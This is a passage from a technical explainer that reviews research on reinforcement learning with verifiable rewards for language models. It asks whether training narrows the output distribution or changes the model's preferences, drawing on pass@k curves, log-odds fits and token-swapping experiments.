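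An example shows which tokens these are. Suppose the mean log-probability is −0.4 and the mean advantage is zero, and take the earlier group with 10 right answers out of 16. A token with probability 0.99 in a right answer has a value of 0.39 × 0.77, or about 0.3. A token with probability 0.01 in a wrong answer has a value of −4.2 × −1.29, or about 5.4. Log-probabilities have no lower limit but can't rise above zero, so the highest values come from rare tokens in wrong answers. Both methods therefore mainly stop training from making rare tokens even rarer, and do much less to stop likely tokens in right answers from becoming more likely.

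Once entropy had levelled off under ordinary GRPO, it was more than ten times as high under KL-Cov. The models trained with KL-Cov were also more accurate. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-32B scored 36.8% with KL-Cov and 21.8% with ordinary GRPO. Averaged over all the benchmarks, KL-Cov's advantage was 6.4 points for this model and 2.0 points for the 7-billion-parameter version.

By comparison, Clip-Higher added only 2 points in *DAPO*, on the same base model and the same test. The table puts that gain beside those from the other techniques, in the order the developers added them:

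| Technique added | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 30% |
| Ignoring answers cut off at the length limit | 36% |
| Clip-Higher | 38% |
| Penalty for answers near the length limit | 41% |
| Equal weight for every token | 42% |
| Replacing problems with all right or all wrong answers | 50% |

KL-Cov's 15-point advantage may partly reflect a weak comparison run, because ordinary GRPO reached 30% in *DAPO* but only 21.8% in Cui and colleagues' experiment. KL-Cov's final score of 36.8% is close to what *DAPO* reached before adding Clip-Higher. The two projects also differed in other ways, so neither figure is a general estimate of how much entropy collapse reduces accuracy.

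The experiment by Jin and colleagues is a cleaner test because it held entropy near its starting value. The model still improved about as much at mathematics as it did when entropy collapsed. If average entropy is a fair guide to effective temperature, a lower effective temperature can't explain that improvement.

However, a model can narrow at the tokens that matter without its average token entropy falling. For example, token entropy rose in one *DAPO* model while its final answers became more concentrated.

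Keeping entropy up also changes what the model can learn. If ordinary GRPO makes a useful but uncommon first step ten times rarer, the model seldom samples that step, so training seldom rewards it. A run that protects rare tokens may therefore learn solutions that the ordinary run never samples. The difference between the two runs' scores therefore does not measure how much of the ordinary run's gain came from narrowing.

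## What many samples per problem reveal

Single-attempt scores don't show whether a trained model can solve any problems that its base model could not. Many researchers have tried to find out by giving both models many attempts at each problem. If the base model solves a problem once in 200 attempts, training may only have made that success more frequent. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts.

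### Estimating pass@k

If a sampled answer is right with probability p, the chance that at least one of k samples is right is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The true p is unknown, and using the observed share of right answers in its place gives an estimate that is too low on average. Yue and colleagues therefore use an unbiased estimator from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). For a problem with n samples, c of them right,

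pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of n, so the fraction is the share of choices that contain no right answer. Suppose 2 of 10 samples are right and k is 3. Of the 120 ways to choose three samples, 56 contain only wrong answers, so the estimate is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. Using the observed success rate of 20% would give 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. A benchmark score is the average of these estimates over all problems.

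The estimate is noisiest when n equals k, because each problem then scores 1 if any sample is right and 0 otherwise. Yue and colleagues set n to the largest k on each curve, so their curves are least certain at the right-hand end, which matters most for their argument. On a set of 30 competition problems, one lucky sample at that end can raise the score by 3.3 points.

### What the comparison can show

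Pass@1 is simply the sampled rate of correct answers. If training raises pass@1 but not pass@k at large k, the natural inference is that it made answers that were already available more likely. The inference does not say how it did so:

| Probability of the right answer | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 34% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 90% | about 100% | about 100% |
| 60% | 60% | 99.9% | about 100% |
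| 98% | 98% | about 100% | about 100% |

If the right answer has only one wrong competitor, a rise in its sampling rate from 60% to 98% is narrowing, because it was already the more likely answer, while a rise from 5% to 90% is a preference change. Pass@128 can't distinguish the two cases because it is close to 100% before and after training in both.

Narrowing alone can lower pass@k while raising pass@1. Suppose each problem has one right and one wrong answer, and the right one has a 60% probability on half the problems and a 5% probability on the other half. Multiplying the log-odds by ten raises pass@1 from 32.5% to 49%, but pass@128 falls from almost 100% to 50%, because the right answers that started at 5% are almost never sampled.

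A rise in pass@k at large k is harder to explain by narrowing, which usually makes rare answers rarer. Such a rise still doesn't prove that the model does something new. If the probability of a right answer goes from 0.1% to 1%, pass@128 on that problem rises from 12% to 72%, yet the base model would probably have found the answer within a few thousand attempts.

### Curves that cross

In April 2025, Yue and colleagues compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions on mathematics, code and problems with images. For mathematics, they tested Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and LLaMA-3.1-8B on six benchmarks, ranging from school arithmetic to olympiad problems. For code and images, they started from instruction-tuned models.

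The trained models were ahead at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Even a trained model that began nearly 30 points ahead on AIME 2024 fell behind at larger k.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and kept another 821 for testing.

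| GRPO step | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Pass@1 on test problems rose mostly in the first 150 steps, while pass@256 fell mostly after that. Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 rose by 3 points and pass@256 fell by 4.

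When Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, all six trained models scored slightly higher than the base model on MATH500 at k = 256 (96.4% to 97.4%, against 96.2%). The model trained with Reinforce++ was also half a point ahead on both the training and the test problems. These differences are small enough to be noise, but they don't fit a general rule that RLVR reduces what a model can solve.

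Pass@1 on the training problems rises more than fourfold. Narrowing a single two-way choice could at most double it, so something else must have contributed. Better formatting may explain part of the rise, since Yue and colleagues gave the base models no worked examples, and these models often produced unformatted or nonsensical answers. Any gain not due to formatting would require a change in which answer the model prefers, or narrowing over many competing answers.

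### Whether the base model already had the solutions

On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a listed range of about 50 coding problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model 20, including one that the base model had missed.

A trained model could solve the same problems by a different route. To check this, Yue and colleagues measured perplexity, which expresses how predictable a text is for a given model:

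perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ ln pₜ)

Here T is the number of tokens and pₜ is the probability that the model gives to token t. A perplexity of 1 would mean that the model gave every token a probability of 1. Under the base model, the trained model's answers had perplexities in the lower part of the range of the base model's own answers. They were therefore typical of what the base model writes when it chooses more probable tokens.

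This is what narrowing would produce, but the evidence is limited to two problems, with 16 answers from each model. Perplexity is also an average, so a solution could depend on a step that the base model would almost never take and still have ordinary perplexity. In a text of 1,000 tokens, lowering a single token's probability from nearly 1 to one in a million raises the perplexity by only 1.4%.

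Distillation gave a different result. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, trained to imitate solutions from the much larger DeepSeek-R1, scored well above its base model at every k. Comparing pass@k curves can therefore show when training widens the range of problems a model can solve.

### Lucky guesses

In mathematics, a model can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, and it is more likely to do so at least once when it has many attempts. Answers on AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer 64% of the time. Lucky answers could therefore inflate the base model's score at large k. This is much less of a problem for code, where a program has to pass a whole set of tests, and Yue and colleagues found the same crossing there.

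They also read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. For AIME 2024, they first removed problems that the base model could occasionally answer without reasoning, which left 18 problems.

| Rarely solved problems | Base model: at least one sound solution | Trained model: at least one sound solution |
|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 24 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
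| AIME 2024, filtered | 5 of 6, plus one unclear case | 4 of 6 |
| Problems with images | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

The base models were not merely guessing on these problems, although the AIME counts are too small to settle the matter.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, checked far more solutions with a language model as the judge. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts a problem as solved only if at least one of K samples has both a right answer and correct, complete reasoning. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with the version trained by *DAPO*.

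On ordinary pass@k, the base model again caught up with the trained model. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to K = 1,024. The gap was especially wide on AIME 2025, which was released after the base model's training data cutoff. The two models differed little on MATH500 and AMC23, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues attribute the Minerva result to its physics problems and free-form answers, which differ from the training problems.

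These results depend on an 8-billion-parameter judge, whose mistakes could favour either model. If it rejects terse but valid reasoning as incomplete, the base model may lose credit it deserves. But if a model reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning 50 times and the judge wrongly accepts 5% of such solutions, it has a 92% chance of accepting at least one. Wen and colleagues ran the judge several times on each solution and reported results under lenient, majority and strict rules. They also checked some of its decisions by hand.

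Wen and colleagues explain why a reward for the final answer can improve the reasoning too. Let q be the share of samples with correct reasoning, α the chance that correct reasoning gives the right answer, and β the chance that flawed reasoning does. With large groups and a reward standard deviation of σ, the average GRPO advantages are

correct reasoning: (1 − q)(α − β) / σ

flawed reasoning: −q(α − β) / σ

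With q = 0.2, α = 0.9 and β = 0.3, these are about +0.97 and −0.24. Training favours correct reasoning whenever α exceeds β, as it does here. This explains how sound reasoning becomes more frequent, but not how a model would discover reasoning it never samples.

The pressure is also weak on questions where flawed reasoning often leads to the right answer. After 180 steps of their own training run, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial share of those correct answers still contained flawed reasoning.

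### Longer training and problems with no initial successes

Some researchers object that the training runs behind the crossing curves were too short or too narrow. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) tested prolonged reinforcement learning. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) cites it as evidence that RLVR can extend a model's abilities on two-dimensional letter puzzles, where the base model does poorly. According to Wen and colleagues, *ProRL* found new reasoning patterns but acknowledged losses in pass@k, and it speculated that earlier studies had stayed within one subject and stopped before real exploration could begin.

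Gains on particular puzzles do not contradict the net losses that *The Invisible Leash* found for ProRL models across many benchmarks. Longer training alone does not fix such losses, since pass@256 fell steadily over 450 steps.

Sun and colleagues provide stronger evidence for new behaviour. Their benchmark, DELTA, includes puzzles adapted from Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry. They wrote new puzzles and invented a programming language for them, so no model could have seen solutions in this form during pretraining. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept tapes that contain a certain colour pattern and reject the rest.

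The base model, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, solved none of the 100 test puzzles in this family in 128 attempts each. That puts its average success rate below about 0.02%. Ordinary GRPO made no progress, because it had no successes to reward.

Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for the share of test cases that a program passed. This helped for about 100 steps, but then progress stalled with almost no complete solutions. When they instead used partial credit only as a warm-up and then switched to a pass-or-fail reward, complete solutions stayed below 1% for about another 450 steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

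A model that only became more consistent at giving answers it could already produce can't easily account for a change from zero successes in 12,800 attempts to near-perfect performance. The change meets the definition of new behaviour, at least for any realistic number of attempts. The long flat stretch also fits the account in which training stalls until rare successes occur. However, the partial credit was essential because it provided information that a pass-or-fail reward would not have. Sun and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends on the reward, the training data and the difficulty, and that RLVR mainly sharpens existing skills in easier settings.

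### A search agent's best of two and best of sixteen

In March 2026, *KARL* (Databricks AI Research, 2026) reported expansion in a model that answers questions by searching a collection of documents. One version, trained to write biomedical reports, started from the open model GLM 4.5 Air. Each report's score reflects how much of the required information it contains, so the paper uses max@k, the average of the best score among k attempts, instead of pass@k.

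After three rounds of training, the model's score on one attempt matched the base model's best of eight, and its best of two exceeded the base model's best of sixteen. Training raised scores at every number of attempts (k) the developers tested. Narrowing among a few available answers would not normally produce this result, but they tested only up to k = 16, and many of the points where Yue and colleagues found the base model overtaking the trained one occurred at larger k. A higher average score also doesn't show that the trained model covered facts the base model could never find.

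A second test in *KARL* used questions that each have a single correct answer. Of the questions that the base model failed in all 16 attempts, the trained model solved 37.2% at least once, even though none of them were used in training. *KARL* presents this as direct evidence of new capability, but doesn't report how the base model does on a fresh set of attempts. If the base model had a 3% success rate on each of these questions, another 16 attempts at each would solve 39% of them without any training.

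### Giving more weight to hard problems

The loss of rare solutions may come partly from the training objective. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes an alternative called MaxRL, which aims to maximise the logarithm of the success probability p instead of p itself. The logarithm can be written as a sum:

ln p = −Σₖ (1 − p)^k / k

The term (1 − p)^k is the chance that k attempts all fail, which is 1 − pass@k. Maximising ln p therefore improves pass@k for every k, with a weight of 1/k. Standard reinforcement learning keeps only the first term, pass@1. MaxRL keeps the first T terms, and more samples per problem allow a larger T.

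The methods differ in how strongly they weight a given improvement in p:

| Success rate before the update | Standard RL | GRPO | MaxRL, T = 16 | Full logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10 | 15 | 100 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 99% | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |

GRPO gives problems the model almost always solves as much weight as those it almost never solves, while MaxRL gives more weight to the hard ones. The code change is small, since MaxRL divides by the mean of a group's rewards instead of their standard deviation.

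In tests with Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on four mathematics benchmarks, MaxRL improved pass@k over both the base model and GRPO in seven of eight cases. GRPO's relative performance again declined at large k. In a much smaller model trained for up to 50 passes through the same arithmetic problems, GRPO pushed success rates on individual problems toward 0 or 1, as expected from narrowing, while MaxRL kept them spread out.

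Reinforcement learning can therefore improve accuracy without losing rare solutions. The higher pass@k may still come from making rare successes more common, because MaxRL learns nothing from a problem when every sample in its group fails.

### Supervised training before reinforcement learning

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, argue that the loss at large k comes from the supervised training that usually precedes reinforcement learning. They pretrained a one-billion-parameter model from scratch and applied different training methods to intermediate checkpoints.

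On school arithmetic, reinforcement learning applied directly to a pretraining checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When supervised training on worked solutions came first, as is usual, it raised pass@32 substantially, and reinforcement learning then raised pass@1 further while pass@32 fell slightly. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the model had already seen solutions to the same questions during supervised training, so reinforcement learning only refined them.

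This cannot be the whole explanation, since the Qwen2.5 base models in Yue and colleagues' mathematics tests had no separate supervised stage and still did worse at large k after reinforcement learning. The small number of attempts may explain part of the disagreement, because a gain at k = 32 could become a loss at k = 256. Formatting may also have affected the comparison, as the prompts included eight worked examples for the untrained checkpoints and none for the trained models. For some early checkpoints, Bansal and colleagues report only the runs in which reinforcement learning worked.

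They also found that checkpoints with a higher pass@k before training tended to have a higher pass@k afterwards. On harder problems, direct reinforcement learning was less effective until they added more mathematical text to pretraining. Even where reinforcement learning expanded what the model could solve, the result depended heavily on its earlier abilities.

### Behaviours other than a correct answer

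The same method works for any behaviour recognisable in an output, such as checking a calculation or mentioning a test. "At least one in k" then measures whether the model can produce the behaviour at all, not how often it does. If training raises a behaviour from 2% to 20% of samples, users encounter it ten times as often, but the chance of seeing it at least once in 128 samples rises only from 92% to nearly 100%.

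Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, call the set of behaviours a model can produce in practice its "accessible support". They count training as creating a capability only if it changes this set. Which behaviours belong to the set depends on the number of attempts and the sampling settings, so anyone claiming that a behaviour is new needs to state both.

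Reach is the right measure for deciding whether training introduced a behaviour or only made it more common. It also matters when a model is widely used, since a harmful behaviour with a rate of one in 100,000 would appear about ten times in a million conversations. A high pass@k is useful in mathematics because a checker can pick out the right answer, but chatbot users normally see a single output, so for most behaviours the sampled rate describes their experience better.

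Recognising the behaviour can also be harder than checking an answer. If an automated judge wrongly flags 0.5% of ordinary outputs, it has a more than 99% chance of flagging at least one of 1,000 samples, even if the behaviour never occurs. Someone has to read the flagged outputs before concluding that a base model could already produce the behaviour.

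## Tracking the model's first choice and its log-odds

Comparing the model's first choice on each prompt before and after training is the most direct way to tell narrowing from preference change, because token-level narrowing never changes the first choice. The log-odds of the behaviour measure how far each preference moved, even on prompts where the first choice stayed the same.

### Two ways to reach 69%

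In the earlier example with 100 prompts, the behaviour had a probability of 60% on 70 prompts and 40% on the other 30, for a sampled rate of 54%. Suppose a later checkpoint has a sampled rate of 69%. Training could have produced this increase by multiplying the log-odds on every prompt by 10 or by adding about 0.68 to each.

| | Before | Log-odds times 10 | Log-odds plus 0.68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts that started at 60% | 60% | 98% | 75% |
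| Prompts that started at 40% | 40% | 2% | 57% |
| Sampled rate | 54% | 69% | 69% |
| Greedy rate | 70% | 70% | 100% |
| Mean entropy of the choice | 0.67 nats | 0.09 nats | 0.60 nats |

Multiplying the log-odds only narrows the distribution, so the greedy rate stays at 70%. Adding to the log-odds makes the behaviour more likely on every prompt, and on 30 of them it becomes the first choice. The sampled rate is the same in both cases, but 100 greedy outputs are enough to distinguish them.

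Entropy also differs here, but only because the shift is small. Adding 4 to each log-odds would lower the mean entropy to about 0.08 nats, slightly below the figure for narrowing, and raise both rates to nearly 100%.

A single prompt can't separate the two explanations unless the model's first choice on it changes. A rise from 60% to 75% could mean that training multiplied the log-odds by 2.7 or that it added 0.69. Telling these apart requires prompts with different starting rates, preferably on both sides of 50%.

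### Fitting a line to the log-odds

With many prompts, an investigator can estimate both effects at once by fitting a line:

L′ᵢ = a · Lᵢ + b + eᵢ

Here Lᵢ is the log-odds of the behaviour on prompt i at the earlier checkpoint, and L′ᵢ is its log-odds on the same prompt at the later checkpoint. The slope a measures narrowing, the intercept b measures a shift common to all prompts, and the residual eᵢ is the change specific to prompt i. Multiplying every prompt's log-odds by 10 gives a slope of 10 and an intercept of zero, while adding 0.68 to each gives a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0.68. This procedure follows from the power rule for narrowing, but it is not an established test.

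Real training may both narrow the distribution and shift it towards the behaviour. If prompts at 60% rise to 95% and prompts at 40% rise to 80%, the slope a is 1.9 and the intercept b is 2.2. The fitted line crosses zero at a starting log-odds of L = −b/a = −1.13, which is a rate of 24%. For prompts that follow the line, the behaviour is now the first choice wherever its starting rate was above 24%. Under pure narrowing, this threshold would stay at 50%.

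The residuals can show learning that the slope and intercept don't. Suppose a model learns to write "Wait" more often after a mistake and less often after correct work. The average rate might hardly change, and the line might have a slope near 1 and an intercept near zero, but the residuals would be positive on prompts with a mistake and negative on prompts with correct work.

The closest published method, from *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), aims instead to correct the overconfidence that models often acquire in training after pretraining. It finds the single temperature that brings the trained model's probabilities for the answers to multiple-choice questions closest to the base model's. If training had only multiplied every logit gap by a, that temperature would equal a. *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of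 Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (2023) includes an older baseline that applies a temperature of 2.5 throughout, as if a were always 2.5.

A single temperature can't account for a change in the first choice. Suppose the base model gives one of two answers a probability of 40% and the trained model gives it 57%. No temperature can bring the trained model's probability below 50%, so the best fit is an infinite temperature. Luo and colleagues state a similar result for any number of answers, although with three or more it can fail, for example if both models give one of the answers a very low probability. They therefore fit the temperature only on questions where the two models' first choices agree. For Gemma-3-12B-Instruct, this reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy on a large multiple-choice exam from 23.7 to 8.6 percentage points. *SupportCal*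 (2026) gives the disagreements partial weight instead of dropping them.

However, dropping the prompts where the first choice changed does not isolate narrowing. When training adds 0.68 to every prompt's log-odds, the first choice stays the same only on the 70 prompts that rose from 60% to 75%. A temperature of 2.7 would fit that rise perfectly, even though the slope is 1. To measure narrowing, the fit needs an intercept and should include the dropped prompts.

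### Limits of the fit

Log-odds are hard to estimate when the behaviour rate p is near 0% or 100%. With n samples, the standard error is about 1/√(n · p(1 − p)). For 64 samples, this is 0.26 at a rate of 60% and 0.9 at 98%. At 98%, there is also a 27% chance that all 64 samples show the behaviour, which makes the estimated log-odds infinite.

Noise at the earlier checkpoint makes the fitted line too flat. In the example with 100 prompts, a true slope of 10 would be estimated at about 6.8 if the starting rates came from 64 samples per prompt. The fitted intercept would be about 0.5, which would look like a shift toward the behaviour. With 1,000 samples per prompt, the estimated slope would be about 9.7.

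When one token determines the behaviour, reading its probability directly avoids sampling noise. But the trained model may still give nearly every option a probability close to 0 or 1, which leaves little variation to fit. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that larger instruction-tuned models often had probabilities near 1, which weakened the correlation between these probabilities and the confidence the models expressed in words.

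A behaviour that can begin with several different tokens causes a more serious problem. In the earlier example, the model began a check with either of two tokens at 30% each, or went straight to the answer with "So" at 40%. Narrowing by a factor of a changes the log-odds of checking to

L′ = a · L − (a − 1) · ln 2

At a = 5, the intercept is −2.8, which looks like a strong shift against checking even though the ranking of the tokens hasn't changed. For a behaviour at 30% with seven alternatives at 10% each, the false intercept is positive, (a − 1) · ln 7. Tracking the log-ratio of two individual tokens' probabilities avoids this problem, because narrowing multiplies that log-ratio by exactly a, regardless of the other tokens.

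The results also depend on the prefix, the text that comes before the choice. Two models can be compared at a given token only if they continue the same prefix, but one of them may rarely write that prefix. In the Countdown experiments by Zhou and Li, the late checkpoint could complete solutions whose openings it almost never wrote, so a comparison from a supplied opening would have missed the main change. Reporting results separately for prefixes from the base model and from the trained model would show how much the choice of prefix matters.

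### How many first choices change

Several groups have compared first choices at every token of a solution. In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen2.5-32B and two versions of it trained with RLVR, one by *DAPO* and one by the SimpleRL-Zoo project. At each position in solutions written by each trained model, they measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between that model's next-token distribution and the base model's. This divergence is zero for identical distributions and at most 0.69.

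The divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for the *DAPO* model and more than 98% for the SimpleRL model. At about 30% of the positions where it exceeded 0.1, the trained model and the base model had the same first choice. At the rest, the trained model's first choice was usually the base model's second or third. Across all positions where the divergence exceeded 0.1, the trained model's first choice was among the base model's top three over 80% of the time for *DAPO* and over 90% for SimpleRL.

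Most large changes at individual tokens therefore reorder options that were already plausible under the base model. Even for *DAPO*, only about 5% of first choices at high-divergence positions had a base probability below 1%. Meng and colleagues caution that these rare cases could still matter for reasoning.

The count of large changes depends partly on the sampling settings. Meng and colleagues computed most divergences after applying a top-p limit of 0.7, which can exaggerate small changes, as in the earlier example of a rise from 69% to 71%. Without the limit, they still found changes at only a small share of positions.

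In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) used solutions written by the base model instead. In four pairs of models, training changed the first choice at only 1% to 4% of positions. On average, the new first choice had ranked between second and third in the base model, and the changes occurred where the base model was much more uncertain than usual. The paper states that the new choice was always among the base model's top five, but its table shows exceptions at up to 0.12% of positions.

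A small change in log-odds can change the model's first choice if the top two tokens are at 51% and 49%, but replacing a token at 95% takes a large change. A token's probability can also rise a great deal without making it the first choice. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that the signed change in a token's log-probability was the best way to identify the small set of tokens that mattered most. Tokens with large increases tended to have fairly low probabilities both before and after training, so a record of first choices alone could miss some of them.

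### Swapping tokens between models

Token swapping tests whether these few changes cause the gain in accuracy. Meng and colleagues let one model write a solution, but sampled the next token from the other model wherever the two distributions differed by more than a threshold. The table gives results on AIME 2024. The number of swapped tokens excludes cases where both models would have produced the same token.

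| Swap | Tokens swapped per solution | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL tokens into base model | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| Base tokens into SimpleRL model | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| *DAPO* tokens into base model | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| Base tokens into *DAPO* model | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

Swapping a few dozen tokens was enough to produce or remove the whole SimpleRL gain, so the gain depends on a small share of tokens. But some swaps were at positions where the first choice stayed the same and the trained model was only more certain of it, so the results don't show how much of the gain comes from narrowing.

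Akgül and colleagues used greedy decoding for both models and replaced the base model's token with the trained model's wherever their first choices differed. This reproduces the trained model's greedy text exactly, so it was guaranteed to recover all of that model's accuracy. Their other tests are more informative. Replacing the same tokens with random alternatives from the base model's top 20 did not help. Using the trained model's choice only where the base model's entropy exceeded 1.2 nats recovered all of the gain for one pair of models and part of it for the others.

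### Keeping only the changed first choices

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, came closer to separating preference change from narrowing. At each step, they compared the first choices of a base model and its GRPO-trained version, using the trained model's choice if the two differed and sampling from the base model if they matched. This hybrid keeps the changed first choices but leaves out any narrowing where the models agreed.

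They sampled at temperature 0.6 with a top-p of 0.95. The MATH-500 results for three pairs of models and for power sampling are below.

| Model | Base, sampled | Base, greedy | Base, power sampling | Hybrid | Trained, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 71.1% | 71.8% | 73.5% | 85.3% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.0% | 74.6% | 78.5% | 87.7% | 89.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.2% | 46.8% | 49.7% | 57.5% | 59.3% |

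Greedy decoding narrows each token's distribution as far as possible, yet it scored within 1.4 points of ordinary sampling for every base model. The trained models scored 12 to 15 points higher than the base models did with greedy decoding. Some intermediate temperature might do slightly better than greedy decoding, but token-level narrowing is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

The hybrid also worked on harder problems. On 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, training raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. The hybrid scored 18.4%, recovering about 90% of the gain while taking only 4% of its tokens from the trained model. The base model's greedy accuracy was 11.7%, or 14 of the 120 problems.

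All the sampling used a temperature of 0.6, so the base model's score already includes the benefit of some narrowing. In a comparison at temperature 1, narrowing would probably account for more of the gain, given how much a lower temperature alone helped one base model in Talwar and colleagues' tests.

The hybrid isn't completely free of narrowing either, because it always takes the trained model's first choice where the models disagree, instead of sampling. Zhang and colleagues tested how much this certainty contributes:

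| Condition (Qwen3-4B, 120 AIME problems) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Same opening, base model's own first choice at each disagreement | 14.7% |
| Hybrid, trained model's first choice at each disagreement | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

The trained model usually begins with "Alright". This one word produced about a third of the gain, perhaps partly because the base model often started by continuing the chat template. Committing to the base model's own first choices added 1.5 points, and switching to the trained model's choices added another 3.7. This breakdown is rough because the effects may interact and the base model's score varied by about 2 points between runs. It still suggests that which token the model chooses matters more than how certain the model is.

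Some of the changes match the running example. In 872 places across 1,920 solutions, the base model's first choice was "So" and the trained model's was "Wait". These are preference changes regardless of how often "Wait" was sampled. The hybrid wrote "Wait" 5.7 times per solution, compared with 0.3 for the base model.

One AIME problem is to count the integer pairs that satisfy an equation. In one hybrid solution, the model counted 51 pairs in one family and 67 in another, for a total of 118. At that point, the base model's first choice was to start a new section, but the trained model's was "Wait". The text after "Wait", still mostly sampled from the base model, removed a pair that had been counted in both families and corrected the total to 117. The base model alone failed this problem in all 16 attempts, while the hybrid solved it in 10.

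When Zhang and colleagues forced the base model to add "Wait"s by a fixed rule, accuracy fell to 4.5%. The trained model seems to have learned where checking is useful, a change that would appear in the residuals of the log-odds fit. However, most of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, and the study doesn't show which replacements produced the gain.

The hybrid also kept more of the base model's diversity. With 256 attempts per problem, it solved 67.5% of the AIME problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model. Only its lead over the trained model was statistically significant. At least in this setting, most of the gain in accuracy didn't require the trained model's full loss of diversity. The hybrid has to run both models at every step, so it is a way to study training rather than a practical replacement for it.

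### Facts that move into the greedy answer

Questions with short factual answers make changes in the first choice easier to see, because there is no long chain of reasoning. *Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO to train three instruction-tuned models to answer such questions directly. The researchers removed test questions about the same facts as the training questions, so the models could not have learned the test answers during reinforcement learning.

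On Natural Questions, a set of questions typed into a search engine, greedy accuracy rose from 30% to 46% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 23% to 37% for OLMo-2-7B and from 21% to 34% for Qwen2.5-7B. Training must therefore have changed the model's first choice somewhere in these answers.

To see where the newly correct answers came from, Yang and colleagues took the questions that each model had failed under greedy decoding. They sorted them by how often the correct answer had appeared in 128 samples before training:

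| Correct answers in 128 samples before training | Share answered correctly by greedy decoding afterwards |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6% to 13% |
| 9 to 16 | about 52% |
| 65 or more | about 84% |

In the last group, most samples were already correct even though the greedy answer was wrong. Narrowing the distribution over whole answers could fix these greedy answers without changing how the answers rank. It poorly explains correct answers that started at around 10%, unless the wrong samples were split among many different answers. Taking the most common of 32 answers barely improved the base models' accuracy, which suggests that some wrong answer was usually more common than the right one.

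In pass@k tests with up to 256 samples, one or two attempts after training often did as well as 16 or 32 before it, but the gap between the trained and base models had narrowed substantially by 256. Together with the greedy results, this points to preference change. Training moved the correct answers to first place, and the base models could already produce many of them given enough attempts.

The gains may be somewhat smaller than these figures. A language model judged the answers, and Yang and colleagues compared its judgements with those of human annotators on 100 outputs from before training and 100 from after. The judge accepted 45 outputs from before training and 59 from after, while the annotators accepted 56 and 64. The judge rejected more correct answers before training than after, so part of the measured improvement may come from answers that were easier for it to recognise as correct.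 The samples are too small to estimate how large that part is.

### What to record at each checkpoint

The evidence needed to separate narrowing from learning is fairly cheap to collect during training, but hard to reconstruct if nobody saves the checkpoints. For each checkpoint, using the same prompts and prefixes throughout, investigators should record:

- the first choice on each prompt, from greedy decoding and, where possible, from the token probabilities
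- the sampled rate and log-odds on each prompt, at temperature 1 with no top-p limit, and the number of samples
- the entropy of the choice between showing the behaviour and not showing it
- how often the behaviour appears in several thousand samples from the base model, which only needs measuring once

Plotting the log-odds over time also helps distinguish between the causes described earlier for a steep rise. One could compare the slope with that of a run trained only to narrow the distribution.

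| Pattern | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| First choices stay the same, slope above 1, intercept near zero | Narrowing |
| Slope near 1, positive intercept, the behaviour becomes the first choice on more prompts | Preference change common to many prompts |
| Positive intercept, but no first choice has changed | A shift that has not yet become a preference change, or narrowing of a behaviour that has many competitors |
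| Slope near 1, intercept near zero, residuals larger than the sampling noise | Training changed when the model shows the behaviour |
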